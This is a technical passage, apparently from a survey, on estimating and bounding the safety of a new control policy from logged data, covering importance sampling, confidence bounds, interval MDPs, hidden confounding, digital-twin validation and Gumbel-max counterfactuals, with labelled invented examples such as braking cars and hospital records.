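Another improvement, step-wise importance sampling, uses the timing of events. A crash after two decisions cannot depend on the next three, so its weight leaves out their ratios. In the braking example, this reduces the average squared weight for such a crash from 363 to 10.6. This still isn't enough for long paths. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports that importance sampling and its variants were unreliable in a physics simulator with paths of up to 1,000 steps, even though the new policy had chosen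 90% of the logged actions.

If the state is Markov, the analyst can avoid the long product. She can instead weight each state-action pair by how often the new policy would visit it, relative to how often it occurs in the log. But she has to estimate those frequencies. For a property like "no low reading for 20 steps", the state must also record whether a low reading has already occurred.

The doubly robust estimator combines reweighting with a model. Let $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ be a model's prediction of the total reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat{V}(s)$ the average of those predictions when the new policy picks the action. For a safety property, the reward can be 1 at the end of a path that satisfies $\phi$ and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from $D_T = 0$, the estimate for one path is $D_0$, where

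$$D_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\left(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)\right).$$

The model makes the prediction, and the weight multiplies only the prediction's error. The method is called doubly robust because the estimated average is correct if either the model or the logged policy's action probabilities are correct. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) applies the idea to sequences of decisions. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill) extends it and reports errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing methods.

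The gain is probably smaller for rare failures. A model might correctly predict that a manoeuvre fails 1% of the time, but it can't predict which runs will fail. When a failure occurs, nearly all of it counts as prediction error and gets the full weight.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

An estimate of 99% safety could easily be wrong when it rests on only a few dozen effective paths. The operator needs a lower bound on the new policy's true safety that holds with, say, 95% confidence. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute this bound from reweighted paths.

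Standard bounds fail here because they depend on the largest possible reweighted performance of a path. Thomas and colleagues show this on mountain car, a test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Across 100,000 paths of up to 20 steps, the average reweighted performance was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was around 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, the most familiar bound of this kind, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the true performance, which is useless because performance was scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

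Their solution is to cap every reweighted value $X_i$ at some number $c$, giving $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true performance $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu \ge \bar{Y} - \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and $V$ are the sample mean and variance of the capped values. A high cap makes the middle term large, and a low one throws away too much of the average. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap on one-twentieth of the paths and compute the bound on the rest, since choosing it on the same data would invalidate the guarantee. On mountain car the 95% bound was 0.154.

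They also tried the method on advertising, using a simulator built from a large company's website data. Users clicked on about 0.38% of the advertisements, which makes clicks about as rare as many safety failures. The new policy's true average was 0.086 clicks per path, compared with 0.0765 for the old one. It took 2 million logged paths to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, with a lower bound of 0.077 clicks per path. A hospital can't collect that many paths, though a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can.

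Approximate bounds need fewer paths. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compared methods on artificial data with the same kind of long tail, allowing each a 5% error rate. The capped bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was much more cautious than necessary. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, had an error rate close to 5%, but this isn't guaranteed for other data. Jiang and Li also observe that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. An approximate bound seems good enough for deciding which policy to study further, but a weak basis for letting one control a ventilator.

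### Learning an interval MDP from the logs

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that strict reweighting bounds need too much data for fields like robotics, and proposes using learned models to build confidence intervals instead. A model can combine parts of different logged runs. If some runs show what happens after braking at 30 metres and others show what happens after braking at 20, the model can predict the result of doing both, even if no logged car did both.

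The analyst must first choose the states. For a braking car, a state might be the distance to the car ahead in five-metre bands, the closing speed in bands, and whether the road is wet. If the bands are too wide, cars in the same state behave differently depending on how they got there, which violates the Markov assumption. If they are too narrow, most states have only a few visits. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) describes a way to keep the bounds valid when each sample gives a set of possible next positions instead of a single point. The method counts only the sets entirely inside a region towards the lower bound, and every set that touches the region towards the upper bound.

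Next comes counting. If the log contains action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $m$ times, and $k$ of those led to $s'$, the point estimate of the transition probability is $k/m$. But 1 out of 2 and 500 out of 1,000 both give 0.5, so each estimate needs an interval. Lally and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, which treats the $m$ visits as independent trials:

$$\left[\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha'}{2};\, k,\, m-k+1\right),\ \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha'}{2};\, k+1,\, m-k\right)\right].$$

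Here $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of a beta distribution and $\alpha'$ is the error rate for this one interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) explains why one might prefer the Clopper-Pearson interval to the narrower Wilson interval. Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least the stated coverage at every sample size, while Wilson intervals can fall short, especially for probabilities close to 0 or 1. This matters here because the probability of a crash should be close to 0.

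The formula is simple when there are no failures. Suppose the car braked hard in some state on 300 runs and never skidded. If the true probability of skidding were $p$, the chance of this record would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1%. (The two-sided interval above puts only half the error rate on each side, so its upper end is about 1.2%.)

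The intervals in a model must all be correct at once, so analysts usually divide the permitted error rate equally among the uncertain transitions. With 1,000 such transitions and 95% overall confidence, each interval gets an error rate of 0.005%, and the upper bound from the same 300 runs rises from 1.2% to 3.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 1,050 runs in that one state.

The result is an interval MDP, a set of MDPs that contains the true one with at least the chosen confidence. The analyst can then find the lowest probability of $\phi$ under the new policy across all the MDPs in this set. The confidence level applies to every policy at once, including one she designs after studying the intervals, whereas the reweighting bound covers only one policy chosen in advance. However, the errors accumulate over the path. If the upper bound on failure is 1% at each of 20 steps, the worst-case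 probability of failure over the whole path is 18%.

Lally and colleagues tested counterfactual bounds on a simulated robot on a small grid, where the new policy's true average reward was known to be 333. For each of 100 recorded paths, they computed lower and upper bounds on what the new policy would have earned, then averaged them. The averages were 183 and 398 with a model learned from 10,000 simulated paths, and 241 and 389 with a model learned from a million. Both ranges contain 333. With the exact transition probabilities, the range was still 249 to 387, because counterfactual bounds also allow for uncertainty about the causal model.

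*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of learning such a model. All three converge to the true probabilities as visits accumulate, but only intervals with an explicit error rate, like those above, provide a guarantee from a finite log.

### Accepting a change only if it beats the old policy

An engineer can use these bounds to approve a new policy only if a lower bound on its safety is above the old policy's safety. But if the engineer tests many candidates on the same log, one that is less safe than the old policy may pass by luck. With two candidates and a 5% error rate per test, the chance of approving a bad one can be nearly 10%. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore uses a fifth of the paths to pick a single candidate and tests it once on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm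 returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that limits where a new policy can differ from the old one. If the log contains an action in a given state fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy did. The method can optimise the probabilities of the remaining actions. A new braking policy might therefore differ from the old one in ordinary traffic but copy it on ice, where the log has few examples.

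SPIBB was tested on a five-by-five grid where the robot moved in the intended direction 75% of the time. Each of 100,000 runs generated a log, trained a policy on it and scored that policy. Ordinary learning from the logs beat the old policy on average but quite often produced a catastrophic policy, even with large logs. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in a log, so a lucky outcome could make a bad action look good. A method that planned for the worst case everywhere did worse still, because its policies kept the robot in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving it to the goal. With SPIBB, the average over the worst 1% of runs was generally no worse than the old policy. In a simulated helicopter task, training without the fallback produced policies worse than the old one, while with a threshold of at least 8, even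 the average over the worst 10% of runs was better than the old policy.

Laroche and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is too loose to explain these results. The proven margin of error is more than 100 with 25 states, four actions, 95% confidence and a threshold of 20 (one of the values they used), while no policy in the task can score above 1. The evidence for small thresholds is therefore experimental. "Improvement" means higher average reward, so if the reward combines comfort and safety, the new policy could give a smoother ride but cause more crashes.

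Two later papers relax the method. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on change that tightens as local uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covers logs of human decisions, where the old policy's probabilities are unknown. It estimates them from the log and reports little loss of performance. Importance sampling on such logs also needs estimated probabilities, and a small error in a small probability can change a weight several-fold.

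More recent work uses conformal methods, which set a safety margin from the outcomes in a calibration data set without assuming a particular model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) limits how far a new policy can depart from a safe one by capping the ratio $\pi'/\pi$. It uses the safe policy's data to find the loosest cap that keeps the expected rate of violations below the user's limit. In the braking example, a cap of 2 at each step would let the car brake with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the 10,000 logged paths would have an effective sample size of about 3,300 instead of 28.

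They report tests on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because fewer evaluations went to infeasible designs. None of the tests involved a physical system under continuous control. Each round in their setting has one context and one action, so applying the method to a pump's whole day would presumably bring back the long product of ratios. The guarantee is also weaker than a 95% bound because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set could let through a policy that exceeds the limit.

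*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) proves an upper bound on the violation rate of a system that combines a conformal estimate from old data with a conformal check during operation. If the estimate and the check each have an error rate of 5%, the bound is 9.75%.

### When the log can't answer the question

The most serious problem arises when the new policy would take an action that the old one never took. Many controllers always choose the same action in the same state, which leaves almost no usable data for reweighting. If the new controller is also deterministic, only paths on which both would have acted identically throughout receive any weight, and these contain no information about the change. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states that every state-action pair the new policy can reach must have a positive probability of appearing in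 the log.

When the condition fails, the direction of the error depends on what the analyst is estimating. Thomas and colleagues prove that unlogged actions make importance sampling underestimate performance on average, so their lower bound stays valid if performance means the probability of staying safe. Reweighting the failures instead gives much less noisy estimates when failures are rare, but unlogged actions then make the analyst underestimate the danger. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses an interval MDP and gives every transition from an unlogged state-action pair a probability interval from 0 to 1, so the worst case includes certain failure. This protection is lost if the analyst has already ruled out a particular failure in the model.

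A few dominant weights are usually easier to spot, but the log can miss the paths that have them. In the braking example, there is a 4% chance that the log contains none of the all-braking paths. The effective sample size would then be about 167 instead of 28, which looks better only because the most important paths are missing. In an extreme case from the *Survey*, 100,000 simulated paths gave a lower variance estimate for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance cannot be lower. Checking the average weight also helps, since it should be close to 1 and would be about 0.67 without the all-braking paths.

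Practitioners often respond by limiting the weights. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a policy for Chess.com. Full reweighting over 256 steps was impractical, so the paper uses only the current step's ratio and keeps it between 0.1 and 10. This is reasonable for comparing puzzle recommendations, but limiting the ratio on both sides can make the estimate too high or too low, so the result isn't a safety bound.

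Rare failures make a policy's failure rate hard to estimate even when the importance weights vary little. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. If the log contains no failures, importance sampling estimates the new policy's failure rate as exactly zero. A bootstrap won't reveal the problem, since every resample also contains no failures. For the braking car, 10,000 logged paths without a crash would put the old policy's crash rate below about 0.03%. Those paths give only about as much information about the new policy as 28 paths run under it, which as a rough guide would put its crash rate below about 10%.

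## Hidden causes in the logs and errors in the model

The methods for evaluating a new policy from logs assume that the log includes everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. A hidden confounder, like the resistance in the drug example, breaks this assumption and can reverse the conclusion. In an invented hospital, doctors could see how ill each of 200 patients was, but nobody entered the severity in the records:

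| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but an analyst who doesn't know the severity sees only the last row, where treated patients died more often. That happened because doctors gave the treatment mostly to people who were already more likely to die.

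To estimate the death rate if the hospital treated everyone, the analyst must weight each group's death rate by the group's share of all patients instead of its share of treated patients. Half the patients are severely ill, so the rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If the hospital treated no one, it would be 35%. Comparing treated with untreated patients in the log makes treatment appear to raise the death rate by 13 percentage points, but it actually lowers the rate by 12.5.

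Neither a longer log nor importance sampling would help. Every patient here has a 50% probability of treatment given the recorded state, so the estimates would stay at 33% and 20%.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) explains that a log has no hidden confounding if every action depends only on recorded information and independent randomness, such as a coin toss. An insulin pump's automatic doses meet this condition if the log contains every input to the pump's software. The patient's manual overrides probably don't, because she may act on information that isn't in the log, such as her plan to go for a run. Logs of automated decisions can also have hidden confounding. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that automated policies in technology firms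 use information that the firms don't log.

### Record, randomise or bound

The simplest solution is to record the missing variable. If the log includes severity, the analyst can do the weighted calculation above. If she can't get severity data, she may be able to use a proxy, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that computes valid ranges from proxies, but it needs further assumptions about how the variables are related.

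When both options are safe enough, the hospital can choose between them at random. Severity then can't influence who gets the treatment, so a simple comparison gives the right answer on average. A carmaker could do the same with two braking settings that its engineers already consider safe.

Otherwise, the analyst can compute a range that must contain the answer. Of the 100 treated patients, 33 died. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of the 100 untreated patients would have died with treatment. If the hospital treated everyone, between 33 and 133 of the 200 patients would die, or 16.5% to 66.5%. The same reasoning gives 10% to 60% if it treated no one. These ranges overlap too much to show which policy is better. Namkoong and colleagues note that such bounds, which go back to the economist Charles Manski, are generally too conservative for choosing between actions.

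### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis narrows these ranges by limiting how much the hidden variable could have influenced the logged actions. For the same recorded history $h$ and any two values $u$ and $u'$ of the hidden variable, Namkoong and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\pi(a' \mid h,u)}{\pi(a \mid h,u')\,/\,\pi(a' \mid h,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

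Hidden information can multiply the odds of choosing action $a$ over action $a'$ by at most $\Gamma$ (gamma). When $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the hospital, the odds of treatment were 80 to 20 for severe patients and 20 to 80 for mild ones, so $\Gamma$ was 16.

The bounds are simple for one decision with a yes-or-no outcome. If a fraction $p$ of the treated patients died, the fraction of untreated patients who would have died with treatment lies between

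$$\frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{\Gamma p + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.33$ and $\Gamma = 2$, this is 19.8% to 49.6%. Averaging each end with the 33% of treated patients who died gives an overall death rate of 26% to 41% if the hospital treats everyone. For other values of $\Gamma$:

| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if no one is treated |
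|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% to 41% | 16% to 27% |
| 4 | 22% to 50% | 13% to 35% |
| 16 | 18% to 61% | 11% to 50% |
| No limit | 16.5% to 66.5% | 10% to 60% |

The two ranges first meet at $\Gamma \approx 1.97$, a value Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity. Reporting it is more useful than reporting the bounds for one chosen $\Gamma$. The analyst could write that the log shows treatment increases deaths, unless hidden information changed the odds of treatment by a factor of about two or more. Any doctor at the hospital could tell her that severity changed the odds by far more than that, so she should withdraw the conclusion. The log still doesn't show that the treatment helps, because the ranges overlap at every larger value of $\Gamma$. For a safety requirement, she could instead report the largest $\Gamma$ at which the upper bound on failures stays below the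 permitted rate.

Analysts define $\Gamma$ in different ways. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compare the odds given the hidden variable with the average odds for everyone in the same recorded state. At the hospital the average odds were 1 to 1, so confounding that measures 16 on the first scale measures 4 on theirs. A report that gives a design sensitivity must also give its definition of $\Gamma$.

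*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises trusting the estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. This advice is good only if $\Gamma$ is realistic, since a small enough value makes any range narrow. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the logged decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows how to calibrate the parameter when part of the process was random. In its job-training example, the organisers assigned eligibility at random, which gives a separate set of bounds. The analyst can then find how large the parameter has to be before the sensitivity bounds become more cautious than the bounds from the random assignment. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) replaces the odds ratio with a number from −1 to 1 that measures the non-causal association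 between action and outcome. This number may be easier to explain to a clinician, but someone still has to choose its value.

### Confounding at every step

Small biases compound over a sequence of decisions, and an insulin pump makes ten decisions in under an hour. Namkoong and colleagues give an example where the actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is good or bad, and it also influences every action. With $\Gamma = 2$, the controller picks action 1 about 59% of the time when the outcome will be good and 41% of the time when it will be bad. Among ten-decision runs where the controller always picked action 1, good outcomes are $2^{10/2} = 32$ times as common as bad ones. An analyst would conclude that always choosing action 1 succeeds 97% of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

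Namkoong and colleagues therefore recommend their bounds for cases where hidden information affects only one decision, at a known time. In sepsis, for example, unrecorded illnesses might influence whether a doctor gives antibiotics on arrival, but the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues find the worst case by fitting a model that predicts the reweighted outcome from the patient's history. In the fit, an outcome worse than predicted counts $\Gamma$ times as much as a better one. With a single decision, this gives the formula used for the hospital.

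A simpler bound divides every good outcome by $\Gamma$, but it is much too loose. At $\Gamma = 4$, it allows a death rate of up to 83% if the hospital treated everyone, although the rate can't exceed 66.5% even with no limit on confounding. The copula paper warns that another published method can also give bounds wider than the assumption-free ones.

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. One simulator modelled children with autism who spoke very little. The adaptive policy started with language therapy and added a speech-generating device at week 12 if progress was slow, while the alternative used the device throughout. The simulated clinicians gave the device to children they expected to benefit, based on impressions they didn't record. In one version of the simulator, the adaptive policy was worse, but ordinary off-policy evaluation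 ranked it higher. The bounds at $\Gamma = 2$ correctly showed that hidden confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the bounds supported it up to $\Gamma = 4.2$.

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method in a sepsis simulator with a true $\Gamma$ of 5. The conclusion that early antibiotics helped held for values of $\Gamma$ up to 5.6 with their method, but only up to 1.75 with the simpler bound. These tests were all designed to satisfy the one-decision assumption. Extending the method to even two to five confounded decisions leads to a harder optimisation problem, which they leave open.

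Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step of a system that runs indefinitely, and bound its long-run average reward. They avoid the exponential growth by assuming that past actions don't influence the hidden variable. This assumption holds for wind acting on a robot, but not for a snack that a patient eats because of an earlier insulin dose. In a small test where the true $\Gamma$ was 3 on their scale, the true average reward was within the bounds for every set of transition probabilities they tried. Exact calculation is practical only with few states, so for larger problems they search for the worst case by gradient descent. The search can stop before it finds the worst case and make the bounds too narrow, which is a serious drawback when they are used to verify safety. Kallus and Zhou recommend using the results to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomised trial, rather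 than to replace either.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a later method that works backwards through the decisions. At each step, it subtracts a penalty for the worst effect the hidden variable could have, based on the average of the worst outcomes. The method is easier to combine with standard planning algorithms, but the penalties still add up over a long path.

Software that replaces people may also lack the information they used. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) computes $\Gamma$ bounds for policies that raise or lower the chance of each treatment. It warns that these bounds apply to a policy that is imposed from outside and ignores the hidden variable, not to an adjustment of what the present decision-makers do. At the hospital, doctors treated half the patients, and 26.5% of all patients died. If software treated a random half instead, 28.75%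 would die, because it couldn't direct treatment to the severe cases. An operator who saw this only as keeping the treatment rate the same would miss the extra deaths.

### Why a log can refute a simulator but not certify it

Testing the new policy in a simulator avoids reweighting logged paths, but the simulator must respond to changed actions as the real system would. Cornish and colleagues study this requirement for digital twins, which are simulators built to predict how a particular real process will respond to interventions. They call a twin correct if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real ones. This standard is interventional, so a correct twin doesn't have to predict what would have happened on one recorded path if the actions had been different.

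Their example is a fleet of cars whose drivers know how old their brake pads are, although the log doesn't record this. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes one with old pads skid, so drivers with old pads avoid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the cars have new pads and stop in 30 metres under hard braking, while the rest would need 50. If only the drivers with new pads brake hard, the average stopping distance for hard braking in the log is 30 metres, but it would be 36 if every car braked hard. A correct twin, which predicts 36, therefore looks less accurate than one that ignores old pads and matches the log perfectly by predicting 30.

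No amount of logged data would fix this. If some runs didn't follow a given sequence of actions, the log doesn't record what would have happened if they had, so many different outcomes are consistent with the same data. Cornish and colleagues show that we therefore can't certify a digital twin from logs without an added assumption, such as no hidden confounding.

But a log can show that a twin is wrong. Suppose stopping distances are always between 20 and 60 metres. The 70% of cars that braked hard averaged 30 metres, and the others would have averaged somewhere between 20 and 60. The fleet's average under hard braking is therefore between 27 and 39 metres, and a twin that predicts 45 must be wrong whatever the log leaves out. In general, if a share $q$ of the runs took the actions in question, with average outcome $\bar{y}$, then the true average lies between

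$$q\,\bar{y} + (1-q)\,y_{\mathrm{lo}} \quad\text{and}\quad q\,\bar{y} + (1-q)\,y_{\mathrm{up}},$$

where $y_{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{up}}$ are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The twins that predict 30 and 36 both pass, so passing isn't evidence that a twin has taken old pads into account.

These bounds are wide for long sequences of actions because few runs follow any one sequence. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by considering particular situations, such as patients whose blood pressure stays low for several hours. If a patient's treatment departed from the sequence after two hours, nobody knows what her blood pressure would have been in the third hour under that sequence. They therefore apply the condition, in this case low blood pressure, to each record only up to the point of departure. They prove that the resulting bounds are valid and that no tighter bounds are possible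 without further assumptions.

The outcome can be any function of the path, such as 1 if a safety property fails and 0 otherwise. With that outcome, the test is poor at detecting a twin that underestimates rare failures. If 70% of runs followed the sequence and none failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and a twin that never predicts a failure would pass.

### Testing Pulse on intensive-care records

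Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the MIMIC-III database from a Boston hospital. They selected 11,677 patients with sepsis and looked at their first four hours in intensive care. Each hour, the action was one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

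They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities and kept the rest for the tests. Each hypothesis was that Pulse's average was not too low, or not too high, in some situation. They then ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting from real patients' initial measurements, with the doses in question. They rejected a hypothesis only if the confidence interval for Pulse's average lay entirely outside the one for the bound. They corrected for multiple tests so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

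Pulse failed at least one test for 10 of the 14 quantities. The results include:

| Quantity | Rejected, using intermediate measurements | Rejected, using only the actions | Pulse's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 | Too low |
| Blood sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 | Too high |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 | Too low |
| Blood glucose | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 | Too high |

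Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. For blood bicarbonate, Cornish and colleagues show two situations, and Pulse was closer to the recorded average in the one where the test refuted it. In another pair of situations, the glucose distributions looked almost the same, but the test refuted Pulse in only one. The test's results differ because they depend on how many comparable patients received other treatment, which determines how much a hidden cause could have distorted the records.

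These rejections are strong evidence because they don't depend on what the records leave out. They do depend on future patients resembling the recorded ones. The tests also provide little information about extreme values, because Cornish and colleagues limited the range of outcomes by replacing values below the 20th percentile or above the 80th with those percentiles. A dangerously low glucose reading therefore counted the same as a mildly low one, which is a problem when a twin is used to check for dangerous readings.

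### Checking causes and effects in existing runs

A simulator that forecasts well under the old policy may still be unsafe for choosing a new one. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* notes that in automated insulin delivery, small simulator biases can be acceptable under past policies but cause unsafe control when the policy changes. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* therefore checks whether neural-network digital twins of people with type 1 diabetes respond plausibly to changes in insulin and carbohydrates.

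Researchers at the University of Sheffield have developed a more general version of this check, called causal testing, in a project named CITCOM. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem that nobody knows a complex simulator's correct output. A tester may still know how the output should change when an input changes. For example, she may know that more insulin should lower glucose, but not to what level. Testers usually check this with metamorphic testing, in which they run the simulator with the old and new inputs and compare the outputs. If the simulator is random, each comparison needs many runs.

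Causal testing uses runs that already exist. The tester draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, collects old runs, states the effect she expects, and estimates it from the data. The diagram determines which other variables the estimate has to adjust for. Suppose past users of an insulin simulator usually tried large doses with large meals. Glucose might then be higher after large doses in the raw data, as in this invented set of 200 runs:

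| | Large dose | Small dose |
|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 80 runs, average 11 mmol/L | 20 runs, average 13 mmol/L |
| Small meal | 20 runs, average 6 mmol/L | 80 runs, average 8 mmol/L |
| All runs | 10 mmol/L | 9 mmol/L |

A tester who ignored the meals would report a bug. If the tester instead gives both meal sizes equal weight, as with severity at the hospital, the averages are 8.5 for large doses and 10.5 for small ones, so the simulator passes. Confounding is easier to handle here than in hospital records because the tester can usually see the simulator's inputs, including the meals. Sometimes inputs are hidden, and *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) applies the approach to software with variables the tester can't see.

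One of Clark and colleagues' case studies is Covasim, an epidemic simulator that several countries used to inform COVID-19 policy. It has 64 input parameters, a single run can take hours, and repeated runs give different results. Its existing tests covered 88% of the code, but many didn't define a correct answer. For example, two vaccine tests just plotted the results of different vaccines for someone to inspect. Clark and colleagues report that, across Covasim and two other scientific models, they could use their framework to infer the results of metamorphic tests from old runs with confounded inputs, without new runs.

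Causal testing also suits medical devices. *Configuration Testing of an Artificial Pancreas System Using a Digital Twin* (Somers, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2025) points out that users may otherwise have to find the right settings by trying them on themselves, which can be dangerous. However, causal testing checks the simulator against the tester's expectations, not against records of the real process as Cornish and colleagues do. If the tester and the programmer both forgot that exercise lowers glucose, the simulator would pass.

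## Reconstructing what would have happened on one observed path

To answer a counterfactual question about a recorded path, an investigator has to work out what noise produced it. Subtraction was enough for the robot in the plane, but when states are discrete, as in the drone example, many noise values lead to the same next state.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that with more than two outcomes, the answer to a counterfactual question can depend on an arbitrary modelling choice. Suppose a patient's next condition is A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the recorded treatment and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another one. A model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths, draw a uniform number and pick the condition whose interval contains it. The patient ended up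 in B. If the intervals are in the order A, B, C, D, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, so the patient would have ended up in C under the other treatment. If the order is A, B, D, C, the number was in the same range, but the patient would have ended up in D.

No data could show which order is right. But the first answer is strange because the model moves the patient from B to C, even though the other treatment makes C less likely and leaves B's probability unchanged.

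### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag propose a model that avoids this. It gives every possible next state its own noise value and picks the state with the highest score:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + G_{s,t}\}.$$

The $G_{s,t}$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Each can be generated as $-\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. A state with probability 0 has a score of minus infinity, so it never has the highest score.

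The model reproduces the MDP's probabilities exactly. Let $E = -\log u$, which has an exponential distribution with rate 1. A state with probability $p$ then has the score $\log(p/E)$, so the state with the smallest $E/p$ has the highest score. Each $E/p$ is exponentially distributed with rate $p$. Among independent exponential variables, each is the smallest with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so that share is $p$.

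### Counterfactual stability

The model also has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the recorded action and $p'_i$ its probability under the new one. If $i$ occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

The outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed outcome $i$. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition because the noise stays fixed, so changing the action adds $\log(p'/p)$ to each outcome's score, where $p$ and $p'$ are its probabilities under the old and new actions. An outcome that scored below $i$ can then score above it only if $\log(p'/p)$ is larger for that outcome than for $i$.

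For the patient who ended up in B, this gives:

| Condition | Recorded treatment | Other treatment | Ratio | Counterfactual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.23 |

Stability rules out A and C but doesn't determine the split between B and D. The 77% and 23% come from the Gumbel distribution. When there are only two outcomes, stability alone determines the answer, and for the drone it gives the two-thirds chance of a crash under the gentler manoeuvre.

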